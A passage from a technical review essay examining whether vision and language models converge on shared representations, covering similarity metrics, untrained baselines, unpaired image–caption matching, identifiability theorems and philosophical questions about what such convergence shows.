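Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score, but the trend remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family.

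These results reopen the question of global convergence but don't settle it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. Shi and colleagues also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best one, but it reversed again, to −0.88.

How the vectors are prepared matters even more. Huh and colleagues cut off unusually large entries before comparing vectors. With this step, the trends with model size in the middle layers of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbour score. When the vectors were only rescaled to length one, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. The neighbour trend remains after calibration, but in this family it reverses with a small change in how the vectors are prepared. I therefore put less weight on any trend with model size than on the finding that matched images and captions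 share more neighbours than shuffled ones.

### Spanning trees

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on it. To separate these differences, the paper uses spanning trees to build a global score that ignores the size of distances.

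A minimum spanning tree is the shortest network of links that connects all the items, so a tree of 1,024 items has 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. Across the same 204 pairs of models, You and colleagues found that all the scores were above chance and that larger models generally scored higher, even after calibration. They conclude that the models also converge on global structure.

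However, the spanning tree mostly reflects local structure. It always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest way to connect the item to anything else. Shi and colleagues calculated that such links make up about 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that a vision model and a language model share. This explains why the tree score and the neighbour score are closely correlated (rank correlation 0.968). The remaining links, which join separate groups of items, overlap more than chance in nearly all model pairs. But Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this overlap grows with model size, which convergence on global structure would require.

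You and colleagues also tested agreement on distances. They kept the shared neighbours or shared links, but gave each one a weight that depends on how well the two models agree on its length:

weight = exp(−|log(d_A / d_B)| / τ)

Here d_A and d_B are the two lengths after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the comparison stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1, and 0.00007 for τ = 0.01.

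| Strictness | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The last row is less damaging than it looks because it requires agreement to within about 1%. The first two rows would fit typical mismatches of 10% to 20%, though even that may not be impressive, since distances between high-dimensional vectors often vary little. It is more telling that the advantage of larger models shrank as the comparison became stricter. If the models were approaching equal distances, larger models should also agree more closely on the lengths.

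The models' distances differ in a less regular way than the stretch between Shi and colleagues' two contrastive learners, as their correction for that stretch showed. This also explains why the models share so few neighbours.

### Untrained networks

Shuffling the captions shows how similar two models would be if their items were unrelated, but not how much of the similarity comes from training. Measuring that requires comparing untrained networks.

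Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, did this with 14 language models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They compared the trained models with copies that had random weights:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score, k = 5 | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Training made the models less alike by both measures. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their common architecture. The shared input probably contributes too, because problems with similar wording or format can produce similar vectors even in a random network. The size of the gap between trained and random models is uncertain, because the same paper also reports a CKA of 0.83 to 0.90 for the trained models on subsets of these problems. The average of 0.612 may therefore depend on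 which layers it includes.

The study included no vision models, and its result doesn't apply directly to images and captions, because an untrained vision network and an untrained language model share no inputs and usually have different architectures. Researchers use the score of about 0.5 between models of the same modality as a realistic upper limit for cross-modal scores. The result casts doubt on that limit, because part of the 0.5 may come from shared inputs rather than from anything the models have learned. If so, the lower scores of cross-modal pairs are weaker evidence of differences in learning than they seem.

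Usama and Chang also found that the trained models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although the pattern reversed in mathematics. The first result fits poorly with the idea that models resemble each other because they have found the right representation. Models can also be similar when they fail in the same way, as with the scientific models that collapsed onto similar representations of unfamiliar molecules.

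### Shared attributes

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers an explanation for why models only partly agree on which items are neighbours. It assumes that every item has a small set of attributes, such as "dog" and "beach", and that a model represents the item by adding up one vector for each attribute. All models use the same attributes for a given item, but they may differ in the vectors, the weight of each attribute, and the noise they add.

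If the attribute vectors are nearly perpendicular and there is little noise, the similarity of two items depends mainly on the attributes they share. Take a photograph with the attributes dog, beach, ball and sunset. The language model gives all four a weight of 0.5. The vision model gives them weights of 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so it cares most about the place. Each shared attribute adds its squared weight to the similarity, provided that the other photograph has the same weights:

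| Attributes in common with the first photograph | Language model | Vision model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, beach, ball | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Dog, beach | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Dog, ball, sunset | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Both models place the photograph in the first row close and the one in the last row far away, although the distances differ. The paper proves a general version of this. Items that share enough attributes are similar in every such model, and items that are similar enough must share many attributes. But this doesn't determine the neighbour lists. In the middle rows, the language model ranks the photograph with the ball and the sunset closer, while the vision model ranks the one with the beach closer. We would therefore expect the lists to overlap partially.

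To test the idea, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors of 30 encoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, in this case 32 to 128 out of 16,384. If the theory is correct, these entries should correspond roughly to attributes. On COCO, the rewritten vectors shared more neighbours than the original ones for most pairs of models, especially for pairs from different modalities. The few exceptions were mostly pairs within one modality.

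Subtracting the average vector from each representation also raised alignment for every pair of models. The PMI argument could explain this, because it allows two representations to differ by a shift, and subtracting the average removes any shift. But many other explanations would fit the result equally well.

The attribute account describes the measurements better than the theorems do, because it predicts similar neighbourhoods without equal distances. But it explains less, because it assumes that all models find the same attributes and that an image and its caption have the same ones. It doesn't explain why a network trained on pixels and a network trained on words should both learn "dog" and "beach", which is the original question in another form.

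### Which premises the measurements test

Improvements in the models have only partly closed the gap between their measured alignment and what the theorems predict. Alignment has levelled off on several tests even as language models have improved, and it shows no trend for close neighbours in a large collection. Further progress should close the gap if the only cause is that the models haven't reached their optima. Given these results, better training alone seems unlikely to close it.

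Another difficulty is that the theorems describe the last layers, but these never gave the best match when Herbst and colleagues compared every layer of several pairs of models on the Wikipedia items. DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B, for instance, agreed most at layers 21 and 30 respectively, before the end of both networks.

The premise of a shared optimum fits the evidence better if read loosely. Balestriero and LeCun's bound for mismatched training pairs is compatible with models agreeing on only a few leading directions, and Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet. They kept only the strongest directions of each representation and calculated the rank correlation between the two models' distances. The correlation peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 as they added the others. For two models of the same modality, the correlation hardly changed as they added directions.

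Models of the same modality agreed on the weaker directions, so those directions weren't just noise. We would expect this pattern if images and text had similar statistics for broad categories but different statistics for details. It doesn't strongly support the bound, because nobody has measured the spectral gaps of real training data, and the attribute account could explain it too.

The measurements are least useful for testing uniqueness. Linear identifiability allows distances and neighbours to differ between representations, so the scores can't confirm it or count against it.

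## Can images and captions be matched without paired examples?

Every similarity score in the experiments so far depends on knowing which caption belongs to which image. If two models' distances really agree, it should be possible to recover the pairs without that information, by searching for the order of captions in which the distances between captions best fit the distances between images. This is a stricter test than a similarity score because the right order has to fit better than every wrong one, and even ten captions have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

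### Symmetry

Let D be the table of distances between images and D′ the table of distances between captions. A matching π assigns caption π(i) to image i, and its cost is

L(π) = Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′_π(i)π(j))², summed over all pairs i < j

In the three-scene world, the encoders of the PMI argument place the two cars 1.18 apart and the dog 1.97 from each car. The correct matching of images to captions has a distance mismatch of 0. Swapping the two cars' captions also gives 0, because the cars are equally far from the dog and the swap changes no distance. The other four matchings give the dog's caption to a car, and each has a mismatch of 1.25. The distances are therefore enough to match the dog to its caption, but not to tell which caption belongs to which car.

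The whitened encoders with two entries do worse because they place all three scenes equally far apart. All six matchings then have zero mismatch, so the correct one can't be identified, even though the image encoder and the text encoder agree perfectly. A failed match therefore doesn't prove that two models have different geometries.

Xu and Kanan (2026) state in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* that if a reordering σ leaves every distance unchanged, then L(π ∘ σ) = L(π) for every matching π, whatever the search method or the amount of data. Their main example is nine equally spaced hues on a standard colour wheel. Rotating the set by any multiple of 40 degrees, or reflecting it, preserves every distance, so 18 matchings fit equally well. Adding more evenly spaced hues only adds symmetries. In a simulation, 64 times as many search restarts barely changed the average error (from 0.638 to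 0.623), whereas nine irregularly placed points gave the right match every time.

They then tested whether a better choice of colours would improve matching in real networks. They chose nine colours that also varied in saturation and brightness, using colour geometry alone. For each of 93 vision-model representations, they split the units into two halves and matched the colours between the halves by distance. They counted a failure as catastrophic if the match put at least half the colours far from their true places.

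| Nine colours | Catastrophic failures | Completely correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Equally spaced hues | 75% | 9% |
| Random colours | 15% | – |
| Colours chosen to avoid symmetry | 2% | 53% |

None of the 93 representations was exactly symmetric for the evenly spaced hues, so near-symmetry is enough to disrupt matching. But both halves came from the same network, so the experiment isolates the effect of symmetry and doesn't test whether images can be matched to text. Exact symmetry is also less likely in ordinary photographs, and Xu and Kanan found no sign of it in a set of 200 everyday objects.

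### What fixes the rotation

Under the theorem of Balestriero and LeCun, some rotation Q turns every text vector into the image vector of the same state. Finding Q is therefore enough to match captions with images, and a researcher who already has enough matches can calculate Q.

The mean and covariance of unpaired data don't determine Q. Applying any rotation R to whitened vectors leaves their mean at zero and their covariance equal to the identity matrix, since R I Rᵀ = I.

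Pairs do reveal Q. For vectors with k entries, Balestriero and LeCun prove that k pairs are enough if their vectors are linearly independent. Put the k text vectors into the columns of a matrix T and the matching image vectors into a matrix V. Then V = QT, so Q = V T⁻¹. Li works out what remains open with only r independent pairs, which is any rotation of the other k − r directions. That freedom has

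(k − r)(k − r − 1) / 2

continuous dimensions. In three dimensions, one pair fixes an axis and leaves the space free to spin around it. A second pair stops the spin but still allows a mirror image, and the third pair rules that out. With 768 entries, as in the base version of DINOv2, no pairs leave 294,528 dimensions open, and 500 pairs still leave 35,778.

These counts assume that the pairs match exactly. Li shows that with noisy pairs, once the number of pairs m is well above k, the error of the fitted rotation shrinks in proportion to √(k/m), so halving the error takes four times as many pairs. Ten photographs of nearly the same dog also constrain the rotation little more than one photograph does.

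Images and captions can sometimes be matched without pairs by comparing the distributions of their encoded values. The whitened encoder with one entry gives the three scenes the values 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. A text encoder might learn the same values with the signs flipped. Both sets have mean 0 and variance 1, but the average of the cubed values is −0.71 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so two unlabelled lists are enough to show that one needs flipping. This fails for an encoder that separates red from blue, with the values 1.22, −1.22 and 0, because flipping the signs gives the same three numbers.

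In more dimensions, the worst case is a bell curve with the same spread in all directions. It looks the same after every rotation, so no statistic of unpaired data can show which rotation aligns the images with the captions. The LeJEPA loss pushes vectors towards this shape. Matching without pairs would be impossible for an encoder that produced it perfectly, and so relies on how real encoders deviate from it.

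Li credits Syrota and colleagues (2026) with using the symmetries of the data distribution to characterise when unpaired alignment is identifiable. A distribution includes how common each item is, as well as the distances between items. If red cars were more common than blue cars in both photographs and text, their frequencies would distinguish them even though their distances don't. But that only helps if photographers and writers tend to choose similar subjects.

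### One rotation for images and text

The pairs used to fit a rotation can also come from a single modality. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues compared image–text models such as CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA, which different groups had trained on different data. They passed the same images through two models and fitted an orthogonal map from one model's image vectors to the other's. After they subtracted the averages, the same map also brought the two models' text vectors close together, although they had used no text to fit it.

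Their explanation starts from the scores f(x)·g(y) that a model gives to image–text pairs. As in Roeder and colleagues' theorem, if two models give the same scores on enough varied examples, their image vectors differ by a linear map A and their text vectors by its inverse transpose. These models also scale every vector to length one, and a linear map that keeps enough different vectors at length one can't stretch anything, so A is orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix equals its inverse transpose, so the same map works for images and text. The researchers also prove that models trained on different datasets can give the same scores, provided each dataset selects its images and its texts independently from one underlying distribution.

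This is good evidence that a rotation can connect whole image–text systems. But all these models learned from image–text pairs (400 million for CLIP), which had already determined how images relate to text inside each model. The result therefore doesn't show that one could match DINOv2 to a language model without pairs.

### From text encoders to classes of images

Pair-free matching works best when the two models process the same kind of data. In *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) trained pairs of identical networks on the same images and looked for the rotation that best overlaid their clouds of vectors. They then used this rotation to connect the first layers of one network to the last layers of the other. On CIFAR-10, the combined network classified 72.8% of images correctly, compared with 73.5% when they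 fitted the rotation on known pairs. The method often still needed some pairs for CLIP's vectors and for English and French word vectors.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues introduced vec2vec in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). It translates between the vectors of different text encoders without paired texts, using adversarial training: the translator learns to produce vectors that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues reran vec2vec alongside two methods that search for a linear map in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026). Their error measure is the share of items that rank ahead of the true match, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On ten pairs of text encoders, vec2vec averaged 0.41 with large variation, while both linear methods were below 0.001. So text encoders share enough geometry for almost perfect matching, at least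 in this test.

When matching images with captions, vec2vec generally performed close to chance. This is weak evidence against a shared geometry, because vec2vec also did badly on text that other methods could match.

The first broad test across images and text matched whole classes. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) averaged each vision model's vectors over the photographs of a class, and each language model's vectors over several phrases naming it. With ten classes, they could check every possible matching and keep the one that made the distances between classes most similar in the two models. A random matching gets 10% of the classes right on average. Most of the vision models did better, and the best DINOv2 results were 80% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes in different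 photographs.

Broad categories alone can't explain these results. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. Random matching within a group gets one item right on average, whatever the group's size. So knowing only which classes are animals and which are vehicles would give an average of two correct matches out of ten, or 20%. A score of 80% also requires agreement within the groups, for example that cats are more like dogs than like frogs.

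Still, the test was favourable because the researchers used class labels to choose which photographs to average, and averaging removes most of the differences between individual pictures. When they let an algorithm group the CIFAR-10 photographs instead, the best accuracy fell to 51%. They also matched larger sets of classes, with good results mostly below 40 classes. However, they had used the true matching to select classes whose distances agreed, so the results show that well-matched sets exist, but not how accurate matching would be on a typical set.

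The search can also fail. On one ten-class problem, two common approximate methods got 34% and 38% of the classes right, while exact search got them all right.

### Individual images and captions

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues extended the test to individual images and captions. They used the images from one half of the COCO training set and the captions from the other half, so no image had its own caption in the data. Their method, GeoWarP, looks for a rotation in two stages:

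1. It groups the images into 30 clusters and the captions into 30 clusters, then matches the cluster centres in the way that maximises CKA. It repeats this on 30 random samples and averages the results to get a first rough match.
2. It finds the rotation that best fits the current match, uses this rotation to match 10,000 images with 10,000 captions one to one, and repeats both steps 100 times.

The researchers tested the matching on separate images with known captions. Over 21 combinations of vision and language models, the average error was 0.154, which means that in a collection of 1,000 captions, about 154 wrong ones would rank ahead of the right one. CLIP, which was trained on paired images and captions, had an error of 0.0006. To classify photographs, the researchers rotated each photograph's vector into the text space and looked for the closest class names. The right class came first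 for 47% of CIFAR-10 photographs (chance is 10%) and was among the top five for 27% of ImageNet-100 photographs (chance is 5%).

The method also worked when the captions came from a different dataset than the images, though somewhat less well, with an average error of 0.236. But both sets of captions describe photographs, so their statistics resemble those of images by construction. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues acknowledge that much text on the web doesn't describe visual scenes and may have less in common with images.

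Matching was easier for pairs of models with a higher CKA, which supports the explanation that the method uses shared geometry. Known image-caption pairs also helped, even when there were far fewer than k of them. For one combination, methods that relied on known pairs needed 100 to 500 of them to perform as well as GeoWarP did with none.

Many of GeoWarP's failures were avoidable. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran the same method on 21 vision–text combinations with five random starts each. Of the 105 runs, 68 failed, which they defined as an error above 0.05. They then combined the vectors of seven vision encoders into one image space and those of three text encoders into one text space, and looked for a single rotation between the two. Combining the vectors requires no image–text pairs, because all the vision encoders can process the same images and all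 the text encoders the same texts.

No run failed with the combined spaces, and the average error fell from 0.146 to 0.010. The encoders hadn't changed, so the earlier failures didn't mean that these models lacked a usable rotation. The combined spaces also had a CKA of 0.73, higher than for any single pair of encoders, perhaps because combining encoders averages out each encoder's peculiarities.

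Even an error of 0.010 means that, on average, about 400 of the test's 40,504 captions were wrongly ranked ahead of the right one. That is 1% of the collection, the same coarse scale at which Koepke and colleagues found stable agreement between neighbour lists. Matching at this scale is accurate enough to find captions about kitchens, but usually not to identify the caption of a particular kitchen.

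### The ImageNet-100 test

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun applied GeoWarP to their own text encoders, keeping its code and settings unchanged. They matched each encoder to DINOv2 using unpaired COCO images and captions:

| Text encoder | Error on COCO | CIFAR-10, top 1 | ImageNet-100, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA, texts of one image, 109M parameters | 0.018 | 86% | 64% |
| JEPA, masked copies of one text, 109M | 0.026 | 78% | 47% |
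| Next token, 109M | 0.287 | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.018 | 83% | 48% |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.006 | 84% | 69% |
| Chance | 0.5 | 10% | 5% |

On the same COCO data, the best result from Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues was 46%, so 64% is an improvement of 18 percentage points. Their best ImageNet-100 result was 56%, but it came from a different setting, so comparing it with 64% understates the improvement.

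This improvement may come from the JEPA representing class names in a way that suits this test, rather than from a better rotation. The JEPA and Qwen3-8B have the same error on COCO, yet they differ by 17 percentage points on ImageNet-100. Paired data also indirectly influenced this pair-free test, because a captioner trained on paired data wrote some of the JEPA's training texts.

The type of training affected COCO matching more than the choice of training pairs did. Both JEPAs matched well, while the next-token model trained on the same texts failed in half of its runs. This fits the argument that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to reach alignment, but Qwen3-8B, a large language model, matched just as well as the JEPAs.

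Flickr30k was a harder test, with only 15,007 images for the search and the captions of 15,007 others. The 109M JEPA trained on different texts of one image ranked the right caption first for 16% of 1,000 test images, where chance is 0.1%. That result goes well beyond matching categories, although it varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 10 percentage points). The next-token model, the JEPA trained on masked copies and CLIP's text encoder all stayed at or below 0.3%. A good rotation does exist for CLIP's encoder, since one fitted on 30,000 known pairs found the right caption for 49% of the images, but the search without pairs didn't find it.

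## If models converge, is what they share a model of reality?

Even if one rotation matched every image to its caption, that would not by itself show that the models share a model of reality. We would also have to infer that their agreement has a common cause, and that this cause is the structure of the world.

### Agreement on a filing system

If thermometer readings and diary entries put a set of days in the same order from coldest to warmest, both probably depend on the weather. Agreement between representations of images and captions similarly suggests a common cause, but that cause might have little to do with the world. Usama and Chang attribute the similarity between language models partly to their common architecture. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour methods that suit the available hardware. But similar methods alone can't explain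 why matched images and captions share far more neighbours than shuffled ones. The additional agreement must come from something the images and captions have in common.

Models may still converge because of how people collected their data. Suppose that a red car, a blue car and a dog appear on a street equally often and in random order. By symmetry, the contrastive learner of the PMI argument would place the three scenes equally far apart. Now suppose an editor sorts photographs of the street into albums for a website, mostly keeping cars with cars and cars of one colour together, and captions each picture. If this sorting produces the same co-occurrence table as the original three-scene world, an image encoder trained on the pictures and a text encoder trained on the captions will both learn that world's distances, with the two cars close together and the dog far away. The encoders agree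 exactly, but the structure they share comes from the editor's sorting rather than from anything that happens in the street.

The derivation by Huh and colleagues allows this, because an event in it can be any variable that indexes observations, "with no further physical meaning". They suggest in a footnote that the joint distribution of these indices may itself be the Platonic reality. On that reading the two encoders do recover reality, but only because "reality" now includes the order of the albums.

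Real datasets have features of this kind too. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out that ordinary photographs record only the light that people can see, usually from human eye level, and that compression discards details people rarely notice. Two flowers that differ only in ultraviolet light look the same in a photograph and will probably get the same description. A vision model and a language model would then both represent the flowers as alike, although a bee, which can see ultraviolet light, might be able to tell them apart.

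### Recovering the variables behind a picture

Theorems of structural identifiability address the inference to the world directly, because they concern the variables that generated the data. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, prove one for InfoNCE. They assume that the world produces pictures as follows:

- Each picture is x = g(z), where z is a hidden vector of length one and all directions of z are equally common.
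- The function g is one-to-one, so the picture determines z.
- The partner of a picture has a hidden vector z̃ with probability density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). Pictures with similar hidden vectors therefore form positive pairs more often, and a larger κ makes this preference stronger. This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere.

The encoder f also outputs vectors of a fixed length. Write h(z) = f(g(z)) for its output as a function of the hidden vector. The proof has three steps:

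1. With unlimited negatives, the loss becomes the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and one proportional to exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ), where τ is the temperature.
2. The cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. With vectors of length √(τκ), this requires h(z)·h(z̃) = τκ z·z̃ for every pair.
3. A map that preserves all inner products up to a constant factor is a rotation with a uniform rescaling.

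So the encoder recovers the hidden vector up to a rotation and a scale. For example, suppose each picture shows a patch of colour whose hue is an angle on a wheel, and κ = 2. A partner of the same hue is then e^(2 − 1) ≈ 2.7 times as likely as one 60 degrees away. An encoder can reproduce this ratio only by placing the two hues 60 degrees apart, so it has to learn the whole wheel, except for where it starts and which way it turns.

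This theorem is closely related to the PMI argument. Under the theorem's assumptions, the PMI of two pictures equals κ z·z̃ plus a constant, so a learner that fits the PMI also recovers the hidden vectors. The conclusion about the world depends on the assumption that the hidden vectors alone determine which pictures form pairs. In the editor's albums, the pairs depend instead on how the editor sorted the pictures.

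### Recovering them from labels

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar theorem for ordinary classifiers. The theorem assumes that each class c has a vector v_c of length one, and that the hidden vectors of its pictures cluster around v_c with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). The function g is again one-to-one, and there must be enough classes whose vectors point in sufficiently different directions.

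If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true odds between classes a and b:

log [ p(a | x) / p(b | x) ] = κ (v_a − v_b)·z

A classifier at its population optimum reproduces these odds with its own label vectors w and a scale β, so

β (w_a − w_b)·f(x) = κ (v_a − v_b)·z

These are the equations from Roeder and colleagues' proof, with the world in place of the second model. With enough classes, they imply that f(x) is a linear function of z. If κ = 2, cats have the vector (1, 0), dogs have (0, 1), and a photograph has z = (0.8, 0.6), then the log-odds of cat against dog are 2 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.4. The classifier's confidence contains information about where the photograph lies between the two classes, even though the photograph is labelled only "cat" or "dog".

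Both theorems could explain agreement between images and text, since two encoders that recover the same hidden vector z must agree. But this explanation still requires one-to-one observation and something in common between the modalities, because images and text would each have to determine the same z. Each would also need suitable pairs or labels. For classifiers, the agreement would be only linear, which doesn't guarantee shared neighbours.

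### Evidence from images

In simulations with ten hidden variables, Zimmermann and colleagues found that a linear map from the learned vectors explained 99.4% of the variance in the hidden variables, compared with 67% for a linear map from the raw observations. The figure stayed above 98% when they changed the distributions to violate the theorem's assumptions, but it dropped sharply when the hidden vectors were so concentrated that positive pairs looked like random pairs. All these simulations kept g one-to-one, so they don't test the assumption that captions most clearly violate.

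The researchers write that the true generating factors of natural photographs are inaccessible, so nobody can calculate such a score for these images. They instead used outlines of pedestrians from driving videos and computer-rendered scenes with known objects and lighting.

One dataset used by Reizinger and colleagues is closer to ordinary photographs. It contains real pictures of a robot arm holding objects, along with the arm's recorded position. They trained a convolutional network only to name the object's category, but its vectors also predicted the two position variables, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.71, compared with 0.14 and 0.44 for the raw pixels. This is good evidence that a classifier can learn more about a scene than its labels contain.

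Reizinger and colleagues' ImageNet test used properties that human annotators had marked, such as whether a photograph is unusually dark. Linear classifiers could predict most of these properties from two trained networks with better-than-chance accuracy. For some properties, including brightness, an untrained network or the raw pixels were enough. The researchers acknowledge that the properties are probably not the true hidden variables. Beating chance on a yes-or-no question is also a much weaker result than the exact linear relationship the theorem predicts.

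### Why the data can't confirm the assumptions

Better datasets would not fully solve this problem. The patches of colour could also be described by a different angle, one that runs quickly through the reds and slowly through the greens. With a suitably adjusted rendering function, this description produces exactly the same pictures and pairs. Only the original angle satisfies the von Mises–Fisher assumption, so the encoder recovers that one. A perfect fit to the pairs therefore shows that a description of the assumed form exists, but not that the pictures were actually produced from it.

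Some assumptions are also doubtful. Reizinger and colleagues note that the possible orientations of an object in space don't form a sphere of the kind their theorem uses.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, take a different approach that doesn't assume a true set of hidden variables. They ask when one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂. They make the same predictions:

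P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model)

Alice explains the observables with a latent variable Λ_A, and Bob with Λ_B. These may be completely different, but both must satisfy **mediation**, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent variable. Alice's latent variable is natural if it also satisfies **redundancy**, which means that it can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone. In one of their examples, X₁ and X₂ are two distant portions of a gas in equilibrium, and the latent variable is the temperature. Either portion is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, and given the temperature, the molecules in one portion carry almost no information about those in the other.

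If Λ_A is natural, it is a function of Λ_B, whatever latent variable Bob uses. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Λ_B is fixed. By redundancy, one can calculate Λ_A from X₁ or from X₂, and the two results always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. So Λ_A has a single value for each value of Λ_B.

The converse also holds. Bob could choose either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's guarantee to cover both choices, each observable alone must determine Λ_A, which is the redundancy condition.

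The theorem allows for small errors. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records which side came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch of tosses nearly determines the record, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the record.

But many worlds have no natural latent variable. Let X₁ and X₂ be two nearby scenes in the three-scene world. The obvious candidate is whether the first scene shows a car or a dog. This has 0.92 bits of uncertainty, of which 0.55 bits remain after seeing the second scene, so redundancy fails badly. Redundancy would hold exactly if cars and dogs never appeared near each other. Mediation would also require the colours of nearby cars to be independent.

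Like Roeder and colleagues' theorem, this one starts from equal predictions and derives a relationship between internal variables. The relationship is weaker because it is a function that can merge values and change distances, so the theorem implies nothing about nearest neighbours. The theorem also concerns latent variables in a probabilistic model, which need not appear as vectors in a network. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited internal capacity to represent natural latents, but they offer this as an intuition, without proof.

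The theorem also requires common observables. DINOv2 and a LLaMA model don't assign probabilities to the same X₁ and X₂, so the condition that their predictions be equal is undefined. One could let X₁ be a photograph and X₂ its caption. A natural latent would then be the content that can be determined from either one alone, which is close to what joint image–text training extracts. But Alice and Bob would both need to know how photographs relate to captions, and neither DINOv2 nor LLaMA learned that from paired data.

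A natural latent can also come from how the data was collected. If a website prints its name on every photograph, any two photographs from that site show the same name. If nothing else connects them, that name is a natural latent. Alice and Bob would both have to represent it, even if it has little to do with the scenes in the photographs.

### Colours in photographs and in text

The colour study by Huh and colleagues allows a rare comparison of real image statistics, real text statistics and an independent standard. From photographs, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, and calculated the PMI of each pair of colours. They converted high PMI into small distances, then arranged the colours as points in three dimensions to match those distances as closely as possible.

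For text, they put 20 colour words into simple sentences and took the vectors from RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, and from a contrastively trained version of it. They arranged these vectors in three dimensions in the same way. All three arrangements roughly matched CIELAB, a standard colour space designed so that distances reflect how different two colours look to people.

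The fitting is unlikely to have produced the match. Huh and colleagues only shifted, rotated, rescaled and, where necessary, mirrored each arrangement of 20 colour words. Apart from the mirroring, this means adjusting seven numbers to fit 60 coordinates. However, they only show the arrangements side by side and do not score how well the arrangements match.

The image result is also less surprising than the text result. Neighbouring pixels often belong to one surface, where the shading changes gradually, so similar colours occur together in almost any photograph. The word "orange", by contrast, does not resemble the word "red". The image arrangement also came directly from pixel counts, so it supports the claim that images and text have similar statistics, but not the claim that vision models learn those statistics.

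The study is ambiguous evidence about reality because CIELAB describes human vision. Red and violet light lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet people see purple as lying between red and blue because of how the eye's three types of colour receptor respond to light. Cameras use three colour channels to suit those receptors, and people choose colour words by how things look. The common cause of the agreement may therefore be the human eye as much as the light itself.

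Philosophers call properties that depend on the perceiver in this way secondary qualities. Ramidi and Scharp illustrate them with John Locke's experiment, in which the same lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand and cold to a warm one. They argue that many words describe how people experience the world rather than how it is in itself.

### Success as evidence

Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories are approaching the truth. Their best argument is that knowledge of how likely events are, separately and together, helps with almost any task, so models that improve at many tasks should move towards it. In their experiments, language models more aligned with DINOv2 also scored higher on tests of common sense and mathematics. However, Herbst and colleagues later found no significant correlation for school mathematics.

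Success at a set of tasks shows that a model has captured what those tasks require. A model trained on the editor's website would be very good at predicting the next picture in an album. That would show that it has learned about the albums, but it would still fail to predict what will drive down the street next. So success is strong evidence that a model has captured reality only if the tasks are varied.

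*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts the realist view with a pragmatist one, which judges a representation by how useful it is for a system's goals. On the pragmatist view, vision and language models resemble each other because they face overlapping demands, and they should differ where their demands differ. This fits the measurements well, since the models agree much more on broad categories than on details. But distinguishing cars from dogs is useful to both kinds of model partly because cars and dogs differ in reality. The two views therefore disagree more about whether all models are heading towards a single endpoint than about broad categories.

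### What a representation is about

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that agreement between models doesn't determine what their representations are about. They rely on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state is active when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, in which case it misrepresents the horse, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case it is accurate both times. A record of what activates the state fits both interpretations.

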